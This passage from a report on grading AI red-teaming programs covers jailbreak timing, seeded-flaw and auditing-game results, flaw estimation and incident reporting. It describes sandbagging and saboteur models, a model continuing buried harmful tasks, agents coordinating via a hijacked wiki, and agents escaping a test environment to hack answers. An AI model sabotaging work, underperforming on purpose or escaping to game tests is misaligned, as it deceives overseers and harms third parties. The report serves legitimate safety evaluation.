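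Developers could make their rates more comparable by agreeing on prompts, attempts and criteria, but current disclosures fall well short of that. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, four of 328 prompts produced a harmful reply. Testers collected five replies to each prompt, so a reader can't work out the rate per reply, which is what matters to a user.

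Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs, which is another reason to grade a program's record keeping. They also stress that much red teaming isn't meant to produce a rate. A team that finds one previously unknown danger has done valuable work, and a grade based on success rates wouldn't reflect that.

### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

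Official testers allow a fairer comparison because the same team attacks several developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested.

Davies said his team broke recent models from some developers in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. The subject of the request mattered even more. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute also found that models with publicly downloadable weights were particularly hard to protect.

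The institute attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much effort and money they put into building, testing and deploying defenses. In data from a public attack competition, models' general ability, as measured by a standard science test, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. This is encouraging for people who want to grade organizations, since what a developer does seems to matter more than how capable its model is.

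But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of red teaming. A developer could have strong safeguards because its red team is excellent, or because it spent heavily on filters that monitor conversations. Davies's team also reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with them on fixes, so some of the strength of the companies' safeguards may come from the institute's testing. Conversely, a good red team might have found every weakness in a model whose safeguards failed in 30 minutes, and executives might have released it anyway.

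Davies himself calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and his team's skills were improving throughout. The institute doesn't name the developers in these comparisons, and it tested their safeguards rather than their red teaming programs. Buyers therefore can't look up a supplier's results, and researchers can't check whether the developers with the strongest safeguards also had the most mature programs.

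The contrast between five hours and ten minutes is a problem for any overall grade because both results come from the same model, and so from the same developer. Davies attributes the difference to deliberate investment in a narrow set of dangers. A hospital worried about leaked patient records would learn very little from a grade that mainly reflected the developer's work on biological weapons.

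## What a red teaming rubric could measure

The hospital would learn more from several separate measures than from one overall grade, especially if the developer reported them for each kind of harm. The table lists six measures that a rubric for AI red teaming could include. A seeded flaw is a known flaw that someone plants in a test system to see whether the red team finds it.

| Item | Quantity | Evidence required | Easiest way to game it | Safeguard |
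|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of seeded flaws found | Sealed list of the flaws; the team's dated reports | Report every oddity as a flaw, or get hold of the list | Include clean models and count false alarms; an outsider keeps the list |
| Missed flaws | Estimated number of flaws that two teams both missed | Both teams' findings, matched by a third party | Give both teams the same methods, so that they find the same flaws | Use teams with different employers and methods, and no contact |
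| Repair | Share of findings fixed within 90 days; share of fixes that survive fresh attempts | Dated records; logs of the fresh attempts | Block the exact prompts in the report | Use new testers who know the harm but not the prompts |
| Influence | Share of serious findings that delayed or changed a release | Dated release plans and decisions | Keep serious findings out of the record | Check the testers' own logs and interview them privately |
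| Coverage | Share of listed threats that got a minimum number of hours | Dated threat list; logs of access and hours | Write the list after the testing | Have an outsider keep a copy from before the testing |
| Forecasting | Accuracy of the team's stated probabilities of failure | Forecasts made at release; later outcomes | Forecast only things that almost never happen | Have an outsider write the questions and judge the outcomes |

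### Seeded flaws

A rubric could measure the share of seeded flaws that a team catches. An outsider adds flaws to a copy of the model, or of the software around it, without telling the team what they are. The outsider might train a model to reveal personal data whenever a request mentions a court case, or give an agent permission to delete files it should only be able to read. The outsider can calculate the share caught because, unlike with natural flaws, the total is known.

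Suppose the team finds 26 of 40 seeded flaws, or 65 percent. With only 40 flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the team's true rate runs from about 50 to 78 percent. If another team found 20 of the 40, the difference could easily be due to chance. Measuring a team's rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 seeded flaws.

As with test prompts, similar flaws provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 40 flaws are four versions each of ten kinds, the interval understates the uncertainty.

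The outsider also needs a strict rule for what counts as a find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), for example, gave three AI models three attempts each at finding six real, publicly known bugs. A model got credit only if it identified the right bug's location, its cause, how an attacker could trigger it and what harm might follow. People judged the answers, because keyword matching couldn't reliably tell the right bug from another one in the same file.

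GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. The models reported 16, 16 and 21 candidate bugs respectively, so counting reports would have ranked the least successful model first. Real bugs make a less artificial test than planted ones, but a searcher may already have read about a public bug.

### Blind auditing exercises

AI researchers have run several tests of this kind, which they call auditing games. One group trains a problem into a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

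*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by adding models with no hidden problem. One team prepared five models, only two of which did worse on some tests than they were capable of. The team could also give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the searchers.

After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, while coin flips would have averaged two and a half.

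The game's rules were better than a rubric that counted only the seeded flaws found, which would have given these searchers 50 percent for the first round and ignored their three false alarms. To win, the searchers had to be at least 90 percent confident about each underperforming model and no more than 50 percent confident that any other model was underperforming, and their evidence had to be clear enough to satisfy a referee.

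Anthropic's researchers had more success against easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it. An automated auditor tested these models and two benign ones. The researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results.

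He correctly classified all five models, three saboteurs and two benign. He was more than 97 percent confident about the saboteurs and less than 50 percent confident that either benign model was a saboteur. The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The game used a lighter version of the checks that Anthropic runs before a release, so it is closer to a test of a real program than most exercises with planted flaws. But a saboteur that tried to avoid detection would have been a harder test.

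People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Taylor and colleagues therefore say that their game, with one team of searchers and few models, can't produce a dependable detection rate. Researchers can restart AI agents as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review many transcripts to confirm them. Another agent solved the 2025 hidden-objective game in 13 percent of attempts, and the rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

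Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting 14 behaviors, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in four versions each. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also reports its tools, hours and number of guesses.

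### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw affects how easily others find it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behavior through documents that described it and others through example conversations. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confessing. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviors. A red team's detection rate could therefore double because the outsider switched training methods, with no change in the team's skill.

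Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined published models with planted behaviors. In one collection, the models' scores for ordinary conversation averaged 86 percent of the original model's. In a second collection of 19 models, a tool that reads a model's internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A team might therefore miss a seeded flaw because the test model is damaged. Training sometimes has the opposite effect, leaving traces inside a model that make the planted behavior obvious.

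Wang and colleagues recommend checking each altered model against the original. The two should have similar general knowledge, hold conversations equally well and produce written reasoning that a judge can't tell apart. The planted behavior should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise. They found that blending the altered model with the original reduced the side effects, though too much blending would also remove the planted behavior.

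Researchers don't know whether planted flaws are generally easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think the flaws they planted may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think underperformance may be harder to detect when it is trained deliberately than when it arises by accident, but they also list reasons it might be easier.

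So a team that finds 65 percent of seeded flaws can't claim to find 65 percent of natural ones. The rate is more useful for comparing teams that search for the same seeded flaws with the same access and time. Those flaws would have to be new and secret, because anyone can download Sheshadri and colleagues' models and practice on them.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many natural flaws remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

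Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws in the model, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. Together the teams found 30 + 24 - 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain unfound. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

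With numbers this small, the estimate is very imprecise. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that corrects for small samples. It gives a total of about 59 flaws, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 42 to 75, so there could be no flaws left to find or more than 30.

The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

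- Both teams test the same version of the model, and nobody fixes anything in between.
- Someone can tell when two findings are the same flaw. This is difficult in AI, because two very different prompts may exploit one weakness. If the judge decided that 15 findings matched instead of 12, the estimated total would fall from 60 to 48.
- One team's finding a flaw doesn't make the other team more or less likely to find it.
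- All flaws are about equally easy to find, although one team may be better than the other.

Shared methods break the last two assumptions and make the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 100 flaws. Testers can expose 60 of them through a chat window, but the other 40 appear only when an agent works on a long task. Both teams use only the chat window. The first finds half of the 60 and the second finds 40 percent, so the counts are again 30 and 24, with 12 found by both. The formula still estimates a total of 60, which implies that 18 flaws remain unfound, when 58 do. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns of the same problem with any group of items that is much harder to find, because both searchers will seem to have found most of what is there.

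Audits of Anthropic's models provide an example of such a blind spot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared ordinary automated audits with longer ones that looked more like real work. In the ordinary audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests at once and kept refusing. In the longer ones, the harmful part was buried in routine tasks, and the model often continued even after noting the problem in its reasoning. The number of transcripts scoring 5 or more for this behavior rose from 4 to 19. Two teams that both ran short audits might agree closely and still miss this behavior.

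Software researchers have tested the overlap method on document inspections. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared the method's estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version tested was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. However, in simulations with two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

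The two results are compatible, since an estimate can be too inaccurate to publish but still good enough to show that a search should continue. A rubric should use the overlap between teams' findings to show when more searching is needed. A high estimate of unfound flaws is a reason to keep looking, but a low one is little evidence that few remain unless the teams worked very differently.

A developer with many users could also measure the chance that a user runs into an undiscovered flaw. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates this from the number of flaws that have turned up only once. If a developer checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds five flaws that each appear in just one of them, the estimated chance that the next conversation exposes a new flaw is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent. In simulations, the estimate was slightly too high on average, which is safer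 than being too low. However, a flaw that appears once in ten million conversations hardly affects the estimate, even if that flaw could help someone build a weapon.

### Repairs that hold

Measuring repairs starts with recording dates. *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework*, a guide to collecting data on software security, has separate entries for when someone discovered a vulnerability, when its tracking record was opened and when a change resolved it. An AI developer should also record when the fix reached users. If it counts only the time between the record being opened and an engineer closing it, its repairs will look faster than they are.

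An average time to fix also leaves out unfixed flaws. A developer that fixes ten trivial flaws in two days each and leaves ten serious ones open for a year has an average of two days. Reporting the share of flaws fixed within 90 days at each severity level would reveal that the serious ones were still open.

The developer then has to show that the fixes work on more than the original prompts. New testers should get a description of the harm, such as "the model reveals another patient's record", but not the prompts that produced it. They need at least as much access and time as the original testers. They should also send legitimate requests, because a model that refuses to discuss patients at all would otherwise pass.

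Suppose the red team reports 50 flaws and the developer fixes 40. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) calls the share fixed "remediation coverage", which here is 80 percent. If new testers can still produce the harm in 16 of the 40 cases, only 24 of the fixes work. The developer has then resolved 48 percent of the flaws, although its records show 80 percent.

### Influence on releases

A rubric should start with the serious flaws that were still open when a release was due, and track what happened to each one. *After Cheap Discovery* points out that flaws found but not fixed are problems the organization knows about and has decided to ship with. The number of releases a red team has delayed is hard to interpret, because a developer with sound models has little reason to delay them.

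For each of these flaws, the appraiser should be able to see whether the developer delayed the release, changed it (for example, by removing a feature) or went ahead. If it went ahead, the record should show who accepted the risk, why, and whether the red team objected. In Anthropic's auditing game, the auditor wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. A rubric for a real audit would need to record who could overrule the auditor.

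A developer could make its red team look influential by announcing an early launch date and then "delaying" the launch to the date it had always planned. Dated internal plans would expose this. Less visibly, managers could ask testers to raise serious problems only in person, so that there is no written finding the developer has to answer. To check for this, an appraiser can compare the official findings with the testers' own logs and interview testers without their managers present.

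The appraiser could also follow a planted flaw after the team reports it, to see whether the report reaches someone who can stop a release. Everyone handling the report would have to believe the flaw was real, and the outsider would have to make sure the altered model could never go to customers.

Much of this evidence will have to stay private. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) examined six red teaming exercises and found that developers had published specific examples of harmful behavior for only three. A buyer would probably have to rely on an appraiser's summary of the decisions.

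### Coverage of a threat list

Testers with little time tend to look for harms that are easy to produce, so a long list of findings can come from a narrow search. Feffer and colleagues describe testers who kept returning to one kind of harm because the model produced it readily, while harder subjects may have gone untested.

To measure coverage, the developer and an outsider agree on a list of threats before testing begins. A threat counts as covered only if testers spend a minimum number of hours on it with suitable access. Hours in a chat window, for example, shouldn't count toward a threat that involves an agent sending email. Suppose the list has 20 threats and the minimum is 20 hours each. If 12 threats meet the minimum and the other eight get only an hour or two each, coverage is 60 percent, even though the team can truthfully say that it tested all 20 threats.

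Feffer and colleagues offer questions that could help make a rubric more specific. They ask which version of the model the team tested, which safeguards were in place, how much risk was acceptable, and whether the testers had resources like those of a real attacker.

Testing hours are hard to verify. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of defenses against jailbreaks, estimated its total testing time by counting the periods in which participants sent queries. The researchers set the length of those periods to match the hours participants reported in a survey, and they acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours. Activity logs would be better evidence, although they miss the time a tester spends thinking.

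A fixed list also leaves out threats that a good red team would find. The rubric could require the team to spend a set share of its time, perhaps a fifth, on unrestricted search. New threats would go on the next list and would not change the coverage figure for the current one.

### Forecasts of failure

A red team that understands a model should have some idea of how the model will fail. Before each release, the team could state the probability of particular failures, such as "an outsider publishes a working method for extracting other users' data within six months". Someone independent of the team would check the forecasts when the time was up.

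The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the table, three teams each forecast the same ten failures, one of which happened.

| Team's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for all ten | 0.10 |
| 10% for all ten | 0.09 |
| 70% for the failure that happened, 3% for each of the others | 0.01 |

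The third team clearly knows something about the model. But the first team, which denied that anything could go wrong, scored almost as well as the second. When failures are rare, a low score alone is not impressive, and the appraiser should compare it with the score from always forecasting the average failure rate. Everyone would look good forecasting very rare events, so an outsider should choose questions whose answers are in doubt.

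The scoring at least rewards honesty, because a team gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Telling a skilled team from a lucky one would take many forecasts over several releases. Some small-scale practice already exists, since auditors in both Taylor and colleagues' game and Anthropic's had to state their confidence about each model.

### Two programs compared

Alder and Birch are two invented developers. Alder has complete policies, a shared catalog of attacks and automated tests for every model update, and it tracks repairs carefully. Birch has a small group of talented testers who log their findings and save their attacks, but it has no shared catalog and doesn't write down goals for its testing campaigns.

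| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Level under a strict staged model | 3 | 1 |
| Seeded flaws found | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Estimated flaws missed by two teams | 4 | 18 |
| Findings fixed within 90 days | 95% | 60% |
| Fixes that survive fresh attempts | 30% | 80% |
| Serious findings that delayed or changed a release | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Who can overrule the red team | Any product manager | Only the chief executive, in writing |
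| Listed threats covered | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The staged score uses the four levels in the handbook chapter *Continuous Red Teaming* and puts Alder two levels above Birch. Birch stays at level 1, however well it does everything else, because it lacks two of the practices required for level 2.

Birch does better on most of the separate measures. Suppose each developer's model has 100 flaws like the seeded ones. Alder finds 30 and fixes 95 percent of them, but only 30 percent of its fixes survive, so it removes about nine flaws. Birch finds 75 and fixes 60 percent of them, and 80 percent of its fixes survive, so it removes 36. That is about four times as many as Alder, even though Birch fixes a smaller share of the flaws it finds.

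Alder missed 28 of 40 flaws in the seeded test, which is a good reason to distrust its estimate of only four missed flaws, compared with Birch's 18. Alder's two teams came from the same firm and worked from the same catalog of attacks, so they found nearly the same things.

Birch isn't the right choice for every buyer, though. It hasn't properly covered nine of the 20 threats, and if one of those is leaked patient records, the hospital should ask for more testing before it buys. Birch also depends on a few people who might leave. A profile of separate measures lets a buyer see both these weaknesses and Birch's strengths, which a single level of 1 or 3 would hide. However, the profile doesn't always identify one best choice.

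### Minimum conditions

Some process items still belong in the rubric because the measures can't work without them. A sensible test for including a practice is whether an appraiser could calculate or check the results if it were missing. Two practices from the case for staged grading pass: records detailed enough to rerun an attack, and a retest after every fix, here by someone who hasn't seen the original prompts. So do two others:

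- criteria for failure and a list of threats, both written before testing begins
- a named person who decides on each release, hears serious findings directly from the testers and gives written reasons for overruling them

A program would either meet these conditions or not, with no extra credit for longer documents. Team size, certificates and purchased tools wouldn't count, because any benefit from them should appear in the detection rate. A ten-person startup could meet all four conditions, though it might have to borrow a tester from elsewhere for the retests. Birch already meets them, so its missing catalog shouldn't keep it at the bottom of a scale.

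*A Security Practices Evaluation Framework* likewise keeps practices separate from results. It also records each project's circumstances, such as team size and data sensitivity, so that researchers can compare similar projects. An AI rubric could do the same. If it combined a developer's practices and results into one score, nobody could use that score to find out whether the practices led to the results.

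### Why an average can hide a fatal weakness

Some buyers will still want one number, but averaging the six measures could hide a zero, as it can in SAMM. A program that scores 5 out of 5 on everything except influence, where it scores 0, would average 4.2 even though the developer ignores every serious flaw its red team finds. Detection, repair and influence are all necessary, so a high score for one can't make up for a zero in another.

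In Anthropic's auditing game, two of the three saboteurs had average scores much like those of the benign models, even though the automated auditor wrote up clear examples of sabotage by all three. The few alarming transcripts had little effect on averages taken over thousands. For example, if 995 transcripts score 2 out of 10 and five score 10, the average is only 2.04. The human auditor caught those two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

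A better summary would show the program's weakest result alongside any average and set a minimum for each essential measure. The minimum for detection has to allow for chance. If the pass mark were 20 of 40 seeded flaws, a team that finds 55 percent of such flaws on average would fail about one time in five. A team that narrowly fails should get a second test with new flaws before a regulator or buyer acts on the result.

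## How to test whether grades predict failures

The six measures are closer than a list of practices to what a hospital wants to know, but nobody has shown that developers who do well on them have fewer serious failures after release. To find out, researchers would have to record the grades first and count the failures later. They would also need to plan the count carefully, because simply comparing grades with known incidents could easily mislead them.

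### A study with sealed grades

Appraisers would grade each developer's red teaming program shortly before a release. The rubric's wording and weights would already be final, so the researchers couldn't adjust them afterwards to fit the results. An outside body, such as a university, would keep the grades sealed until the study ended, so that developers, buyers and the people looking for failures wouldn't know them.

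The researchers would also define a failure before the first release. For example, they might count it as a failure if, within 12 months of a model's release, someone gets it to reveal another user's records and can do it again on the version the red team tested. The attack has to work on that version because the team couldn't have caught a flaw introduced by a later update. Three judges who don't know the grades would decide each case. Removing the developer's name from the file would help keep the grades hidden, though an expert might still recognize the model.

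One outside group would then test every model for the same amount of time, perhaps 200 hours, with the same access and the same list of harms. Testers improve with practice, so a model tested in December faces more skilled attackers than one tested in January. The group could check for this by occasionally retesting an older model. If the testers took five hours to break that model in January but only two in December, results from the two months would not be directly comparable.

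To be worth paying for, a grade should also have to predict failures better than the developer's size and its record on earlier releases. Company revenue was the best predictor of cyber insurance claims in Gallagher Re's data, and a buyer can look up revenue for free.

The one exception to the seal would be that appraisers must warn the developer if they find an immediate danger. The researchers would record the warning, because that developer would have had help the others didn't get.

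### How the comparison could go wrong

With few developers, grades can appear to predict failures by chance. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord took part and the rubric put three of them in the top group. If grades were unrelated to failures, those three would all have fewer failures than the other three one time in 20. A complete split in either direction would happen one time in ten, so even a rubric that sorted the six perfectly would not meet the usual 5 percent standard in a two-sided test.

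Counting releases instead of companies gives a larger sample but can exaggerate the evidence. If a developer puts the same faulty filter in five releases and attackers get past it every time, the study records five failures that all come from one mistake.

Popular models attract more attackers, so outsiders find more of their flaws. A similar detection bias may have distorted the early Scorecard study of open-source packages. Equal outside testing removes this bias from the planned tests but not from incidents that users and criminals reveal, so the researchers should report test results and incidents separately.

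More capable models can do more harm, and their developers may also test them more thoroughly. In the invented figures below, programs with high grades have half the failure rate of programs with low grades, both for more capable models and for less capable ones.

| | High-graded programs | Low-graded programs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of strong models | 30% | 60% |
| Failure rate of weak models | 10% | 20% |
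| Share of releases that are strong models | 80% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | 26% | 28% |

The overall rates are nearly equal because the high-graded programs mostly release strong models. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, which leaves even fewer releases in each comparison.

Some failures are never discovered, which makes a company's record look better than it should. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and made about 18,000 posts there over two months, passing messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office.

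A grade can also change the behavior it measures. A developer that learns of its low grade might hire ten more testers and release a sound model, which would make the grade look wrong even though it prompted the improvement. Sealing the grades prevents this, but it also means the study tests them before developers have any reason to meet the criteria only on paper. The researchers would need to repeat the study once buyers had started using the grades.

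### How many releases the study needs

Suppose 40 percent of releases from low-graded programs have a failure, compared with 20 percent from high-graded ones. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of releases needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8))² / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 82

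The 0.3 is the average of the two failure rates, the 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The two groups together need 164 releases.

This assumes that releases by the same developer are no more alike than releases by different developers. If they are more alike, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of releases per developer, which the table assumes is four, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one developer's releases. ρ is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than those of different developers, and 1 if the releases all succeed or fail together.

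| Correlation (ρ) | Releases needed in each group | Developers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 107 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 132 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 205 | 104 |

There are far fewer frontier developers than that. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies. If each made four major releases a year, the study would have 36 releases after one year and about a 25 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 164 releases would take about four and a half years, even with no correlation between releases.

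Waiting longer wouldn't solve the problem. If the correlation between releases from the same developer is 0.2, nine developers can never provide more information than 9 / 0.2 = 45 independent releases, however many models they publish. Adding dozens of smaller companies would increase the sample size, but a rubric that works for 30-person firms might not work for Google.

Rarer failures require a much larger sample. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4 to 2 percent would take about 1,140 releases in each group. Researchers therefore have to count something more common than disasters, such as serious jailbreaks within the 200 hours of outside testing.

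Mistakes by appraisers also raise the number of releases the study needs. If they put 15 percent of programs in the wrong group, the failure rates of 40 and 20 percent would appear as 37 and 23 percent. The study would then need about 167 releases in each group, twice as many as before.

Researchers who study open-source software have far more cases to work with. Zahan and Williams started with more than 2.1 million packages and still had 146,951 after discarding 93 percent for missing or unsuitable data. There are so few frontier AI developers that a study of them would need usable data from every one.

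### What incident data exist

Most incidents in public databases came to light through the press. The AI Incident Database relies on people submitting reports, while the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers news articles. Neither can give a failure rate, because they don't record releases that caused no trouble. Famous companies also get more coverage. A news story about a hospital's chatbot may not name the model behind it, let alone the version.

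Official incident reporting is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). A separate reporting duty covers AI systems in high-risk uses. For those systems, the European Commission (2025) wants its monitoring to match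 the OECD's framework where possible, which would make EU and OECD records easier to combine.

The EU's definition leaves gaps. The Next Web notes that a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline, and that the reporting duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

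The most serious gap became visible in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable in the EU but that similar incidents in the future may not be. Mission Local reported that a California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A study that relied on California's count would have missed one of the year's best-known AI incidents.

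Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't know whether an incident meets those conditions without the information a report would give them.

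Even the incidents that qualify will be of little use to outside researchers. California's law, as published by CounselStack, requires developers to report within 15 days, but they need to give little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymized and aggregated, so outsiders could not match an incident to a developer's grade. The law does let officials pass reports to other state agencies, one of which could compare the incidents with the sealed grades and publish only the result.

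New York's law takes effect the same day and sets a 72-hour deadline, and its reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, which may not persuade it to report something embarrassing. California does accept reports from the public as well, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

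Developers' own disclosures are more detailed, but the companies choose what to include. OpenAI explained the Hugging Face hack five days after Hugging Face had reported the break-in. Anthropic and Meta later publicized similar incidents, which California's law didn't cover either, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so a study based on disclosures would make the more candid companies look worse.

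OpenAI also let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate the hack. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response, and that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular weeks earlier. Their findings therefore can't settle whether better testing would have caught the problem, which the study's judges would have to decide. The hack also happened before the model's release, so a study that counted only post-release failures would leave it out. Researchers should therefore keep a separate count of failures inside the companies.

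### Tests that need fewer developers

Checking whether independent appraisers agree is the cheapest test and should come first. Goldenson and colleagues give instructions for software assessments that would suit red teaming too. The appraisal team splits into two groups with similar training and experience, which see the same evidence and rate it without conferring. The first group has to leave documents in the order it received them so that its sorting doesn't give the second group hints. A stricter version would let each group choose its own interviews.

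Some assessors doubt that assessments are consistent. In the trials of SPICE, the process assessment standard, nearly 30 percent of assessors and nearly 40 percent of the people they assessed thought the results depended too much on the assessment team's expertise and judgment.

Good agreement between teams would show only that the grades are repeatable, though poor agreement alone would be enough to reject a rubric. A small trial can't measure agreement precisely. If two teams graded 20 programs as high or low and agreed on 16, kappa would be about 0.6, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.95.

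Forecasting the next outside test would come closer to measuring predictive validity, and the results would arrive within weeks. Before the testing starts, someone who has seen only the grades predicts which of two models will take longer to jailbreak. If the grades were useless, these predictions would be right about half the time. If the true success rate were 75 percent, about 30 independent pairs of models would be enough to distinguish it from chance with 80 percent power.

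Nine developers make 36 pairs, but because the pairs overlap, they provide much less evidence than 36 independent pairs would. Comparing the forecasts with those of a second forecaster, who knows only the models' abilities and the companies' sizes, would show whether the grades improve predictions. Success would mean that the grades help predict test results, though they might not help predict harm in real use.

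Researchers can also follow one developer as its grade changes, much as Harter and colleagues followed one software division for twenty years. This rules out differences between companies as an explanation. Suppose a developer starts retesting its fixes with new testers in March, and the serious flaws that outsiders find in each release fall from eight to four. Better tools across the industry could have caused the drop. But that becomes less likely if a second developer makes the same change in September and its count stays at eight until then and falls afterward. The researchers would need data from several releases before each change, because companies tend to reform after an unusually bad release. Such a study could show that a better grade goes with fewer failures within a company, but not that a buyer can use grades to choose between companies.

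Random assignment would give the best evidence that a practice prevents failures. A company with 40 product teams could randomly choose 20 to get an extra month of red teaming before release. The other 20 would get the usual testing, and the extra month later if it proves useful. Outsiders who don't know which teams got the extra month would then test all 40 products.

With 20 products in each group, the company should count flaws instead of recording only whether each product failed. If outsiders usually find about ten flaws per product, with a standard deviation of four, the trial could reliably detect a fall of about 3.5 flaws per product. A yes/no measure would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 40 to 20 percent.

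The teams may all build on the same AI model, so a fix to that model would help both groups and make the extra testing look less useful than it was. Counting flaws in each product's own software and settings separately would reduce this problem. The trial could justify giving points for the practice, but it wouldn't validate a whole rubric or show that the practice works at other companies. The company would also learn whether the extra testing was worth a month's delay.
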